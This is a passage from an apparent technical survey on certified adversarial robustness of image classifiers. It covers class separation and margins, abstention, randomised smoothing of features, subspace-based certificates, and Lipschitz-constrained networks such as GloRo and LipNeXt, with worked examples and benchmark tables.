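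Even a favourable bias can take effect slowly. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) train two ReLU units on two points, −1 and +1, with opposite labels. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, the best position. After many steps, the boundary's distance from 0 is roughly a constant, which depends on the initial weights, divided by the logarithm of the number of steps. Halving that distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps. If the constant is 1, the boundary is still about 0.07 from 0 after a million steps. This reduces the margin by only about 7%, far less than averaging does with many clusters.

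### Finer labels

In the cluster setting, training labels name the class but not the cluster, so training on them does not push the network to distinguish clusters within a class. Li and colleagues therefore train a network to predict the cluster, then add up the predicted probabilities within each class. Their second theorem shows that each hidden unit in this network aligns with a single cluster centre. With k clusters whose centres have length √d, the network withstands perturbations of order √d, while perturbations of order √(d/k) are enough to fool the network trained on class labels.

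The finer labels do not guarantee this outcome. Li and colleagues construct another network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly but still fails under perturbations of order √(d/k). Its unit for each cluster responds to that cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class, so an attack can still use the shared direction. Gradient descent does not find this network, so its implicit bias helps robustness here.

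The proofs require exactly perpendicular cluster centres and a dimension of at least order k^10, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is ten billion, up to a constant factor. Even so, the same averaging occurred in a simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, and the same remedy worked.

Li and colleagues also trained deep networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, once with all ten labels and once with the classes merged into two groups of five. On the two-group task, the networks trained on ten labels were more accurate under ℓ2 attack, which supports the idea that coarse labels reduce robustness. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train on ten labels and are still easy to fool, so if averaging explains their weakness, it must be over unlabelled subclasses within the ten classes.

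### Fixed collapse, vanishing margin

Alqithami's four-point construction, mentioned earlier as a stronger version of the ramp example, makes no assumption about training.

The two points of class 1 have first coordinate 1/4, and the two points of class 2 have first coordinate 3/4. Initially, the first feature falls linearly from 0.98 at class 1 to −0.98 at class 2, and its sign decides the label. The second feature is ±0.2 and only separates the two points within each class. Alqithami then subtracts a narrow triangle from the first feature just to the right of class 1 and adds one just to the right of class 2. Each triangle is zero at the data points, reaches its full height of 1.96 at a distance η, and is zero again at 2η. A step of η to the right therefore flips the label at all four points.

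For every η, the within-class scatter (the mean squared distance from a feature vector to its class centre) is 0.04, the between-class scatter is 0.96, the logit margin is 1.96 and the cross-entropy is 0.13. Only the behaviour between the points changes:

| Width η | Lipschitz constant L | Feature margin divided by L | Input margin at class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no triangles | 3.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
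| 0.1 | 23.5 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| 0.001 | 1,964 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The certificate is exact at class 1 in every row. Dropping the second feature would collapse each class completely to a single feature vector, with the two vectors opposite each other, but would not change the input margins.

The triangle construction rules out any theorem that derives a minimum margin from clean features, scores and losses alone. Alqithami does not suggest that trained networks contain such triangles. Testing whether trained networks are fragile for a similar reason requires measuring how far their features move under attack.

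### From the constructions to trained networks

These examples all show that well-separated classes don't guarantee a large margin, and they are consistent with the bound that divides the feature margin by L. They differ in how much they explain about networks used in practice. Gao and colleagues' theorem applies to linear networks with exact outputs. The cluster theorems cover real training, but only of two-layer networks on nearly perpendicular clusters.

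Raw photographs do not form such clusters, but Li and colleagues found approximate ones in the image embeddings of CLIP, a large pretrained network. A small classifier trained on those embeddings with two-group labels showed the predicted averaging. Because an attacker changes pixels, any margin in the embedding space must be divided by the Lipschitz constant of CLIP's feature map, which these theorems do not bound.

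The predicted loss is also modest when there are few clusters. Averaging lowers the margin from 0.71 to 1/√K, a factor of 2.2 for ten clusters and 7 for a hundred. A 50-fold loss would require thousands of unlabelled subclasses.

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) connects compression to sensitivity without assuming clusters. It studies weight matrices in which a few directions dominate. If a matrix stretches 100 directions by a factor of 1 each, the root of the summed squares is 10. A matrix with the same root that acts on only one direction stretches it by a factor of 10, so its Lipschitz constant is ten times as large. The paper uses this effect to derive an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a whole network. A larger upper bound does not prove that a network is fragile, but in the paper's experiments more compressible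 networks were easier to attack, even after adversarial training.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, study another form of compression, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, and an attack can exploit the interference between them. Stevinson et al. present this as a complement to explanations based on the data or the architecture, rather than as the single root cause.

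## Guarantees that replace the Lipschitz assumption

For most trained networks, the true Lipschitz constant L is unknown, and computable upper bounds on it are usually too large to give a useful radius. A radius certified in feature space then guarantees nothing about the input, as *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) points out for classifiers that compare feature vectors with stored examples.

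Some guarantees do not require a bound on the trained network's L. They rely instead on restricting the directions in which an attacker can move the features, averaging the feature map over random noise, or classifying images by the low-dimensional structure of the data.

### Restricting the attacker in feature space

*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an imperceptible change to an image can move its feature vector any distance. Every classifier would fail if the attacker could also choose any direction, so the paper restricts the movement to a random subspace through the vector's original position, such as a random line. The attacker knows the subspace, the network and the classifier before choosing a point.

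Against this attacker, separation does not help a classifier that must label every point of feature space. Suppose a ball is so large that nearly all feature vectors lie close to its centre, relative to its radius. At least one class is assigned to at most half of the ball's volume. Moving the ball so that it is centred on an example of that class changes its contents very little, so about half of its points or more still have other labels. A random point in the ball lies in a random direction from the example, so the attacker succeeds along about half of all directions or more. A linear classifier does even worse, because nearly every line crosses its boundary.

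The remedy is to let the classifier abstain. The rule of Balcan and colleagues finds the training example whose features are nearest to the input's. If the distance is below a threshold τ, the rule returns that example's label. Otherwise it abstains. Before any inputs are classified, a cleaning step deletes every training example within a distance s (the separation parameter) of an example from another class.

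To cause an error, the attacker must now bring the features within τ of a training example from a wrong class. Suppose the nearest such example is at distance D, and the attacker can move along one random line in n dimensions. The lines that pass within τ of a point at distance D form a narrow double cone, which contains at most a share (τ/D)^(n−1) of all directions. With m training examples, the probability of an error is therefore at most

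m (τ/D)^(n−1)

This again depends on τ and D only through their ratio. For 50,000 training examples, it is below 1% in 512 dimensions if τ/D is below 0.97, but in ten dimensions τ/D has to be below 0.18.

If the attacker can use a random subspace of j dimensions, a wrong example at distance D typically lies about D√(1 − j/n) from that subspace. The guarantee holds only if this distance is well above τ, so it weakens as j grows and disappears when j equals n.

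A small τ makes errors rare, but the rule then abstains often. It answers on an unperturbed image only if the image lies within τ of a training example, so it needs small within-class spread as well as large separation. For example, suppose 100 balls of radius τ/2 cover the features of a data set and each contains at least 1% of the images. Then, with 99% probability, 922 random training images will include at least one in every ball, and the rule will answer on every image in the balls.

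Balcan and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 features from contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images apart. An ordinary linear last layer made errors on 5.6% of unaltered test images and on all images attacked along a random line. With τ and s both set to 2, the rule made errors on 4.1% of unaltered images, abstained on 3.3%, and made errors on 4.8% under attack. Without the cleaning step, it made errors on 33.4% under attack.

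These attacks moved the feature vectors directly and did not change any pixels. An attacker who changes pixels follows the gradient, which steers the features towards a rival class. The theorem allows for some preference among directions, because its error bound grows only in proportion to how strongly the attacker's subspaces favour particular directions, but it does not hold when the movement is aimed. Small pixel changes may also be able to move the features in any direction, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and these feature vectors have only 512.

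Balcan and colleagues call their model an abstraction and recommend adding abstention to an already trained network. They do give a feature map that fits the model closely. The data lie at points with whole-number coordinates, the attacker can move a point by at most 1/4, and the map moves every displaced point far along a random direction specific to the nearest data point. Even in this case, the guarantee is weaker than a certified radius, because a perturbation may still change a correct answer to "don't know".

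### Averaging the features over noise

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If one label wins a share p of the votes, the certified ℓ2 radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16. This certificate works for any classifier and does not use class separation.

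Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, average the feature vectors instead of the labels. In few-shot learning, a network has to recognise new classes from a handful of labelled examples. It assigns an image to the nearest class centre, here called a prototype. Let f be a feature map whose outputs have length at most 1, and let z be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The smoothed map is

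g(x) = E[f(x + z)]

However erratic f is, g has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ. To see why, write the average as an integral of f(y) weighted by a Gaussian density centred at x. Moving x changes only the density, so we can differentiate the density and leave f alone. The rate of change of g in a direction v of length 1 is

E[f(x + z) (z · v)] / σ²

The length of an average is at most the average of the lengths, and f has length at most 1, so this rate is at most E|z · v|/σ². Since z · v is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, its average absolute value is σ√(2/π), and the rate is at most √(2/π)/σ.

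The number of dimensions cancels out because only the noise along v matters. The constant can't be improved in general, since a map that jumps from −1 to +1 across a hyperplane attains it at the hyperplane after smoothing. The proof uses only the length of f's outputs. Normalising the features therefore doesn't weaken this bound, even though it can greatly increase the Lipschitz constant of an ordinary feature map.

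The certified radius is the feature margin of g(x) divided by this constant. If c₁ is the nearest prototype, the distance from g(x) to the boundary with a rival prototype c₂ is

(‖g(x) − c₂‖² − ‖g(x) − c₁‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖)

and the feature margin is the smallest such distance over all rivals. The theorem by Pautov and colleagues as printed squares the length in the denominator, but its own proof gives the formula above. The square would make the radius too large for prototypes less than 1 apart.

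The theorem also considers only the two nearest prototypes, though the boundary with a more distant prototype can be closer. Suppose g(x) is at 0 on a line with prototypes at 0.5, 0.55 and −0.6. The boundary between the first and second prototypes is 0.525 away, but the boundary between the first and third is only 0.05 away.

For example, if the prototypes c₁ and c₂ have length 1 and are at right angles, and g(x) = 0.8c₁ + 0.1c₂, then the squared distances from g(x) to the prototypes are 0.05 and 1.45. The feature margin is therefore 1.40/(2 × 1.414), or 0.495. With σ = 0.5, the Lipschitz constant is 1.60 and the certified radius is 0.31.

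More noise lowers the constant but also brings the classes closer together in feature space. Suppose the input is a single number and f is +1 between −1 and 1, where the first class lies, and −1 everywhere else. The prototypes are +1 and −1. The table shows the effect of noise at input 0, where the input margin is 1 before smoothing.

| Noise σ | Lipschitz bound | Feature margin | Certified radius | Input margin after smoothing |
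|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.19 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.53 | none | none | wrong label |

As σ increases, the radius first grows because the constant falls faster than the feature margin. Beyond about σ = 0.7 the margin falls faster, so the radius shrinks. At σ = 1.5 so much of the noise lands outside the interval that the label flips.

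The required noise is large for images. With ten prototypes of length 1 in a simplex arrangement, the feature margin is at most 0.745, so the certified radius is at most 0.93σ. Certifying the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 therefore requires a σ of at least 0.54, more than half of the colour range. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, and certifying that radius requires a σ of at least 1.9. A feature map trained only on clean images is unlikely to keep the classes apart under such noise, so Pautov and colleagues added noise to some of the training images, which made the smoothed classifier more robust. They did not measure how much the noise reduced the separation.

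The average over all noise has to be estimated from samples, so each prediction needs many forward passes. On photographs of birds, certification took about 0.04 seconds per image with batches of 1,000 noisy copies and 4.7 seconds with batches of 100,000. Sampling error also makes the squared distance from a sample average to a prototype too large on average. Pautov and colleagues avoid this bias by taking two independent sample averages, subtracting the prototype from each, and taking the dot product of the results. The expected value of that product is exactly the squared distance from the true average to the prototype.

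The resulting guarantee is probabilistic because each confidence interval can miss the true value with a small probability α. By the paper's count, a certificate for K classes fails with probability about (K + 1)α, or 0.6% for five classes and α = 0.001. The classifier abstains when the intervals for the two nearest prototypes still overlap after the maximum number of samples, which happened for 1.2% to 3.8% of test images. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

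### Using the structure of the data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) first show, in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small volume. Suppose all images lie inside a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, away from its edge, and a classifier withstands ℓ2 perturbations of size ε on at least a fraction 1 − δ of them. Then at least one class has at least a fraction 1 − δ of its images in a set whose volume is at most e^(−nε) times that of the region the classifier assigns to that class. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, this factor is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

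Robustly classified images occupy little volume because they lie at least ε inside their region, and trimming a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional region removes nearly all of its volume. An n-dimensional ball that shrinks from radius 1 to 0.99 keeps only 0.99ⁿ of its volume. The small-volume condition is therefore weaker than it sounds, since a set can have a tiny volume and still reach almost to the edge of the region.

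Concentration is not sufficient either, because two classes could concentrate on the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Each class must have at least a share 1 − δ of its images in its own set and at most a share γ within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Some classifier then has a robust error of at most δ + γ. This extends Yang and colleagues' theorem on r-separated classes to classes that come close together in a few places. For example, two classes could lie on thin sheets that cross at right angles in a cube. If the cube has sides of length 2, the sheets are 0.01 thick and ε is 0.05, then 10.5% of each class lies within 2ε of the other.

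Neither this theorem nor the earlier one gives a method for building the classifier. Pal and colleagues build one for classes that lie near different low-dimensional linear subspaces, so that scaling and adding a few training images of a class can reproduce any other image of that class. The classifier looks for such a combination and returns the most common label among the training images in it.

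Its guarantee comes from the geometry of a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. The polytope consists of all vectors d for which s · d lies between −1 and 1 for every training image s, so each image contributes two faces. To classify an input x, the method finds the point of the polytope nearest to λx, where λ is a constant. It then takes a vote among the labels of the training images whose faces contain this point. The vote is the same for any other input whose nearest point lies on exactly the same faces, so that input gets the same label.

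Suppose the training images are (1, 0) from one class and (0, 1) from the other, and λ is 2. The polytope is then a square with sides of length 2, centred at the origin. Multiplying the input (0.9, 0) by λ gives (1.8, 0), and the nearest point in the square is (1, 0), on the right-hand face, so only the first training image counts towards the prediction. The same is true of every input whose first coordinate is above 0.5 and whose second is between −0.5 and 0.5. The input can therefore move almost 0.4 to the left, almost 0.5 up or down, or any distance to the right without changing the prediction.

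The guarantee depends on class separation through the angle between training images. If the second image is at an angle θ to the first, the input can move towards it by up to tan(θ/2)/λ before the voters change. With λ = 2, this distance is 0.5 at 90 degrees and 0.044 at 10 degrees. Because the angle is measured between images rather than feature vectors, the bound doesn't require dividing by the Lipschitz constant L.

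The certificate is valid for any set of training images. The subspace assumption affects whether the votes are correct. The certificate can be loose because it stops applying as soon as the set of voters changes, even if the new voters have the same label.

Pal and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, with images scaled to length 1 and 10,000 training images. It labelled about 97% of test images correctly. For comparison, they smoothed an ordinary network with Gaussian noise. Its certified accuracy fell below 10%, the level of guessing, at an ℓ2 perturbation size of about 0.06. They then attacked the smoothed network using only perturbations inside the subspace method's certified regions. These attacks pushed its accuracy below 10% once their size reached about 0.4, while the subspace method's labels provably do not change under the same perturbations.

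This comparison favours the subspace method, since the attacks never leave the regions where it has a guarantee. Other attacks left those regions and changed its predicted labels. Finding the largest ℓ2 ball inside a certified region is impractical in high dimensions, because the calculation needs a constraint for every corner of a face. To get ℓ2 radii, Pal and colleagues also applied randomised smoothing to the subspace classifier. Finding the voters for one image took 11.7 seconds on a single processor.

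The CIFAR-10 experiments applied the method to feature vectors from other models, including a network trained to match human judgements of similarity. So the certificates cover changes to the features, and the paper leaves open whether small pixel changes could move those features outside the certified regions.

### What each guarantee assumes, and what can be checked

| Guarantee | The data | The attacker | The network |
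|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace (Balcan and colleagues) | Classes far apart in feature space, with training examples close to most images | Any distance, but only within a random subspace of feature space | No limit on L |
| Smoothed features (Pautov and colleagues) | No condition for validity, but a useful radius needs classes that stay apart under noise | Any change to the input with an ℓ2 size below the radius | Feature vectors of length at most 1 |
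| Data subspaces (Pal and colleagues) | No condition for validity, but accuracy needs classes near different subspaces | Any change that stays inside the certified region | None if the method works on pixels |

The conditions for smoothing are the easiest to check. Normalisation enforces the limit on feature length, and more samples reduce the remaining uncertainty. The feature margin comes from the same samples, so every certificate already accounts for the separation lost to noise.

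For the subspace method, solving the optimisation problem for an image gives its certified region. Labelled test images show how often the votes are correct. A finite sample can't establish that a whole class concentrates near a subspace, but an individual image's certificate does not depend on that.

In the analysis by Balcan and colleagues, the distances between features are easy to measure. After supervised contrastive training, 94.3% of CIFAR-10 test images were closer to a training example of their own class than to any example of another class. The assumption that the subspace is random is much harder to check. An attack on the pixels can refute it by bringing features within τ of wrong examples far more often than the bound allows, but a failed attack doesn't confirm it, because a stronger one might succeed.

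## Networks built to be certified: what is proved and what is lost

Designers can also keep a network's Lipschitz constant L small by construction. One forward pass then gives a certified radius, the logit margin divided by √2 L. This requires no sampling, and the radius holds for perturbations in every direction. However, it can be far smaller than the input margin, and networks with small constants usually label fewer clean images correctly.

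### Loose Lipschitz constants

The usual upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L is the product of the layers' spectral norms. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 5 and leaves the second unchanged, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has norm 5, so the product is 25, but together they multiply every vector by 5. The radius certified using the product is therefore a fifth of what the true constant would give.

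Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, measured this loss on CIFAR-10. For an ordinary network, the product of the layer norms was above ten million, while the steepest slopes that a search found near test images averaged only 96. After training with GloRo, their method for making networks certifiable, the product was 15.8, and a search over the whole input space found a slope of 11.0. The true global Lipschitz constant lies between these two numbers, so multiplying norms overestimated it by a factor of at most 1.44. If the constant were 11.0, using it in the certificate would raise certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 from 58% to 64%.

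Using a global constant where a local one would do weakened the guarantee more. The same GloRo network's steepest slopes near the test images averaged 3.7, about a third of the global value of 11.0. Computing the exact local constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so a practical method needs an upper bound that is quick to compute.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, get a local Lipschitz bound by removing units whose output is constant under the permitted perturbations. For each image, they compute the range of values that each unit's input can take. A ReLU whose input stays negative always outputs zero, so they can remove its row in the preceding weight matrix and its column in the next one, which leaves matrices with equal or smaller norms. They also cap each ReLU at a learned maximum, so that units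 whose input stays above the cap are constant too.

One of their examples shows how much this can help. Two layers each multiply three coordinates by 3, 2 and 1, a ReLU capped at 1 follows each layer, and the last layer adds up the three outputs. The global bound is 3 × 3 × √3, or 15.6. For the input (1, −1, 0) and perturbations of size up to 0.1, the first unit's input stays between 2.7 and 3.3, above the cap, and the second unit's stays negative. In both layers, only the third unit can vary, so the local bound is 1. Without the caps, the first unit would also vary, and the bound would be 12.7.

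On CIFAR-10, training with this local bound raised the certified accuracy of a ReLU network at 36/255 from 51.3% to 54.3%. Applying the bound to a network already trained with global bounds raised it only to 51.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from learning weights that suit the local bound. The drawback is that the norms differ from image to image. For one layer, the iterative calculation of the norm took 137 steps on average.

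### Corners

Some looseness comes from the kinds of layer a network uses. For example, a ReLU network can compute |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, as max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). The first layer maps x to (x, −x) and the last adds the two results. Each of these layers has an ℓ2 norm of √2, so the product of their norms is 2 and every certificate is half the input margin. The product is too large because it covers the case where both ReLUs are active at once, which never happens.

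Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, proved that no choice of weights avoids this problem under the ℓ∞ norm. We can add up all the changes in the slope of the network's output along a straight line through input space, then add the size of the slope at each far end. A ReLU can't increase this total, and a linear layer can increase it at most by a factor equal to its norm. The total is therefore at most twice the product of the norms.

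For the absolute value, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and the product is at least 2. A zigzag with nine corners and slopes of +1 and −1 has a total of 20, so any ReLU network that computes it has a product of at least 10, even though the zigzag's Lipschitz constant is still 1.

Huster and colleagues extend the result to ℓ2 by stating that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. This is false, since the layer that copies x to (x, −x) has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and a spectral norm of √2. A weaker limit does hold in ℓ2. Brau and colleagues note that a plain stack of ReLU layers with norms of at most 1 cannot represent the absolute value.

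Replacing ReLU with the MinMax activation function removes this limit. MinMax takes two numbers and outputs the larger one first, so it only reorders them and never changes a vector's length. A network can compute |x| by mapping x to (x, −x)/√2, applying MinMax, subtracting the second output from the first and dividing by √2. Both linear layers then have norm 1. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, switching from ReLU to MinMax raised GloRo's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.3% to 58.4%. ReLU can also work in a residual layer, which adds its input to its output, since x + 2 max(−x, 0) equals |x|. Designers can prove that the whole layer has Lipschitz constant 1 without multiplying the norms of its parts.

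MinMax networks are still piecewise linear, so their scores consist of flat pieces joined at creases. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) shows that this also makes certificates loose. With a single constant L, the edge of the certified region is a set of points with equal scores, which has flat faces in a piecewise linear network. These flat faces cannot exactly match the curve formed by points at a fixed ℓ2 distance from a corner of the decision boundary.

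Suppose one class contains the points of the plane whose coordinates are both negative, and the other contains the rest. The score max(x₁, x₂) has Lipschitz constant 1 and is zero on the boundary. At (1, 1) it gives a certified radius of 1, but the nearest boundary point is the origin, 1.41 away. In 100 dimensions, the point whose coordinates are all 1 has a certified radius of 1 and an input margin of 10.

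The certificate can fail over large regions where most points are robust. It fails at radius ε throughout the interior of the cube of side ε that touches the corner from outside, but in ten dimensions only 0.25% of that cube lies within ε of the boundary.

A wide enough network can approximate the curve with many small faces. Leino tested this on points in the plane that lie at least ε from a right-angled boundary. A network with two hidden units can represent this boundary and is robust at every point, but some of the points have no certificate. A trained network with 20 hidden units certified more points, and one with 200 certified nearly all of them.

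Networks with too few units tended to flatten the corner, which caused wrong labels rather than missing certificates. Part of this looseness may therefore show up as lower clean accuracy. Training also favors rounding off only the corners near training images, so test images near other corners may remain uncertified. Leino proposes activation functions that allow curved scores.

### Norms and rival classes

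Dividing an ℓ2 certificate by √d to get an ℓ∞ certificate can waste a factor of up to √d, about 55 for CIFAR-10, though it wastes nothing for a linear score that weights all pixel values equally. The largest of the usual ℓ2 benchmark radii, 108/255, converts to an ℓ∞ radius of only 1.95/255, less than a quarter of the standard 8/255. Working in ℓ∞ from the start avoids the conversion, but Leino and colleagues found that the product of layer norms is a loose bound in that norm.

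The generic factor √2 in the certificate can also make the certified radius smaller than necessary. Suppose the feature map has Lipschitz constant 1 and two classes have the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The difference between their scores has constant 0.63, the distance between the two vectors. If we instead treat the two scores as one function, its constant is 1.34, and the factor √2 raises this to 1.90. For a lead of 0.6, the certified radius is 0.95 by the first method and 0.32 by the second. A cruder method adds the separate constants of the two scores, 1 + 1, and gives a radius of 0.30. Leino and colleagues start with this version, then replace it with the constant of each score difference.

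The waste is greatest for classes with similar weight vectors. It disappears when the weight vectors are unit vectors arranged in a simplex, because √2 times the norm of the last layer then equals the distance between any two of them. For ten classes, both values are 1.49.

### Training for a tight certificate

Much of this looseness depends on the weights, so training can reduce it. GloRo adds an extra class to the network, meaning "no certificate". If the network predicts class j, the extra class gets the score

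max over i ≠ j of ( f_i(x) + ε K_ij )

where K_ij is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of f_j − f_i. This is the highest score that a rival could reach, relative to class j, under a perturbation of size ε. The extra class therefore wins whenever the certified radius falls short of ε. Since it is never the correct label, ordinary cross-entropy training penalises the network unless it labels an image correctly and certifies the label.

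GloRo uses only global constants, a choice Leino and colleagues justify with a theorem. If local constants certify radius ε for a classifier at every point of some finite set, then some other classifier gives those points the same labels and certifies them with its global constant.

For two classes, the new classifier gives every input the label of the nearest point in the set. Its score is the signed distance to the decision boundary, so it certifies every input's margin exactly. The original classifier is robust at radius ε at every point in the set, so points with different labels are more than 2ε apart, and the new boundary is more than ε from every point in the set.

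This classifier memorises the set, so the theorem doesn't show that training will find a good network or that the certificates will extend to new images. In the CIFAR-10 figures above, training did shrink the product of norms.

For many of these networks, Huang and colleagues report both accuracy under a 100-step gradient attack and certified accuracy. The table gives percentages of CIFAR-10 test images at 36/255, all for the same eight-layer architecture. "Undecided" is the share of images that the network labels correctly with and without the attack but that have no certificate.

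| Training | Activation | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 87.5 | 32.5 | 0.0 | 32.5 |
| GloRo | ReLU | 70.7 | 63.8 | 49.3 | 14.5 |
| Local bounds | ReLU | 70.7 | 64.8 | 54.3 | 10.5 |
| GloRo | MinMax | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 | 10.8 |
| Orthogonal layers | MinMax | 75.3 | 67.7 | 59.2 | 8.5 |
| Local bounds | MinMax | 77.4 | 70.4 | 60.7 | 9.7 |

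The true robust accuracy of the GloRo network with MinMax lies between 58.4% and 69.2%. Looseness in the certificate therefore lowers its certified accuracy by at most 10.8 percentage points, and a stronger attack might reduce the upper bound. For most images without a certificate, either the network predicts the wrong label or the attack changes its prediction.

A slower method of certification can nearly close the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. Huang and colleagues used a state-of-the-art verifier, which analyses the network's units in detail, on a slightly different ReLU network trained to be easy to verify. The network's accuracy under attack was 52.4% and its certified accuracy was 51.1%, but its accuracy on clean images was only 57.4%.

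In the table, GloRo with MinMax has clean accuracy 10.5 points below that of ordinary training. Accuracy falls because the loss function penalizes small margins and the layer-by-layer bound rules out some useful functions. Limiting L alone would not reduce accuracy, because dividing all scores by a constant leaves every prediction unchanged. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, GloRo reached 35.5% clean accuracy, against 35.9% for an ordinary network of similar size, but it certified only 22.4%.

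A certificate requires an upper bound on L, but most implementations estimate spectral norms with the power method, which repeatedly applies the matrix to a vector and approaches the norm from below. For a matrix that stretches one axis by 5 and the other by 4, a starting vector halfway between the axes gives a first estimate of 4.53. Using that estimate would make the certified radius 10% too large.

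Underestimates during training can sharply reduce certified accuracy. When Huang and colleagues ran two steps from a fresh random vector for each batch, the trained network had 76.7% clean accuracy but only 0.5% certified accuracy. Certified accuracy was 54.3% when they started the two steps from the vector saved in the previous round.

Implementation errors can also make a certifier unsound. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

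### Networks with a constant of 1

A designer can build every layer to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 instead of penalising large constants. Orthogonal matrices are the main tool, because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. For a chain of any number of orthogonal matrices, the product of the norms and the true Lipschitz constant are both exactly 1.

Gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal. The simplest remedy is to penalize departures from orthogonality, but this keeps the matrix only approximately orthogonal. An exact method computes the matrix from unconstrained parameters. For example, if A is a matrix whose transpose is −A, then (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ is orthogonal. The orthogonal layers in the table above use this formula, called the Cayley transform. Such formulas slow training because the network has to evaluate them at every step.

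Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, change the optimiser instead. Each update multiplies the orthogonal weight matrix by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity, exp(Δ), where the transpose of Δ is −Δ. When the step is small, the first few terms of the series I + Δ + Δ²/2 + … approximate exp(Δ) accurately enough. The small errors build up, so after every pass through the data the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

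The network also has to combine information from neighbouring parts of an image. Most image networks do this with convolutions, which replace each value with a weighted sum of nearby values. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with values wrapping around at the image's edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to +1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may flip the sign of every value.

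LipNeXt mixes channels with orthogonal matrices and shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, with equal numbers moving up, down, left and right. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 falls from 73.2% to 53.6%. The activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged.

The table compares LipNeXt with three earlier designs, using figures from Hu and colleagues. Cayley (2021) uses the transform above. AOL (2022) rescales its weight matrices so that they become nearly orthogonal during training. BRONet (2025) builds its layers from reflections and had the highest clean accuracy among the earlier designs. The radii are ℓ2 distances, and 36/255 is about 0.14. The last LipNeXt row for each CIFAR data set shows results for a larger network that was also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

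| Data set | Network | Clean (%) | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, extra images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cayley | 43.3 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
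| CIFAR-100 | AOL | 43.7 | 33.7 | 26.3 | 20.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, extra images | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

LipNeXt had the best deterministic results on nearly every measure in January 2026. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter LipNeXt network for each of two radii. At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt had 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy. BRONet had reached 49.3% and 37.6%, or 52.3% and 40.7% with artificial training images, which LipNeXt did not use here. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt had 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier network.

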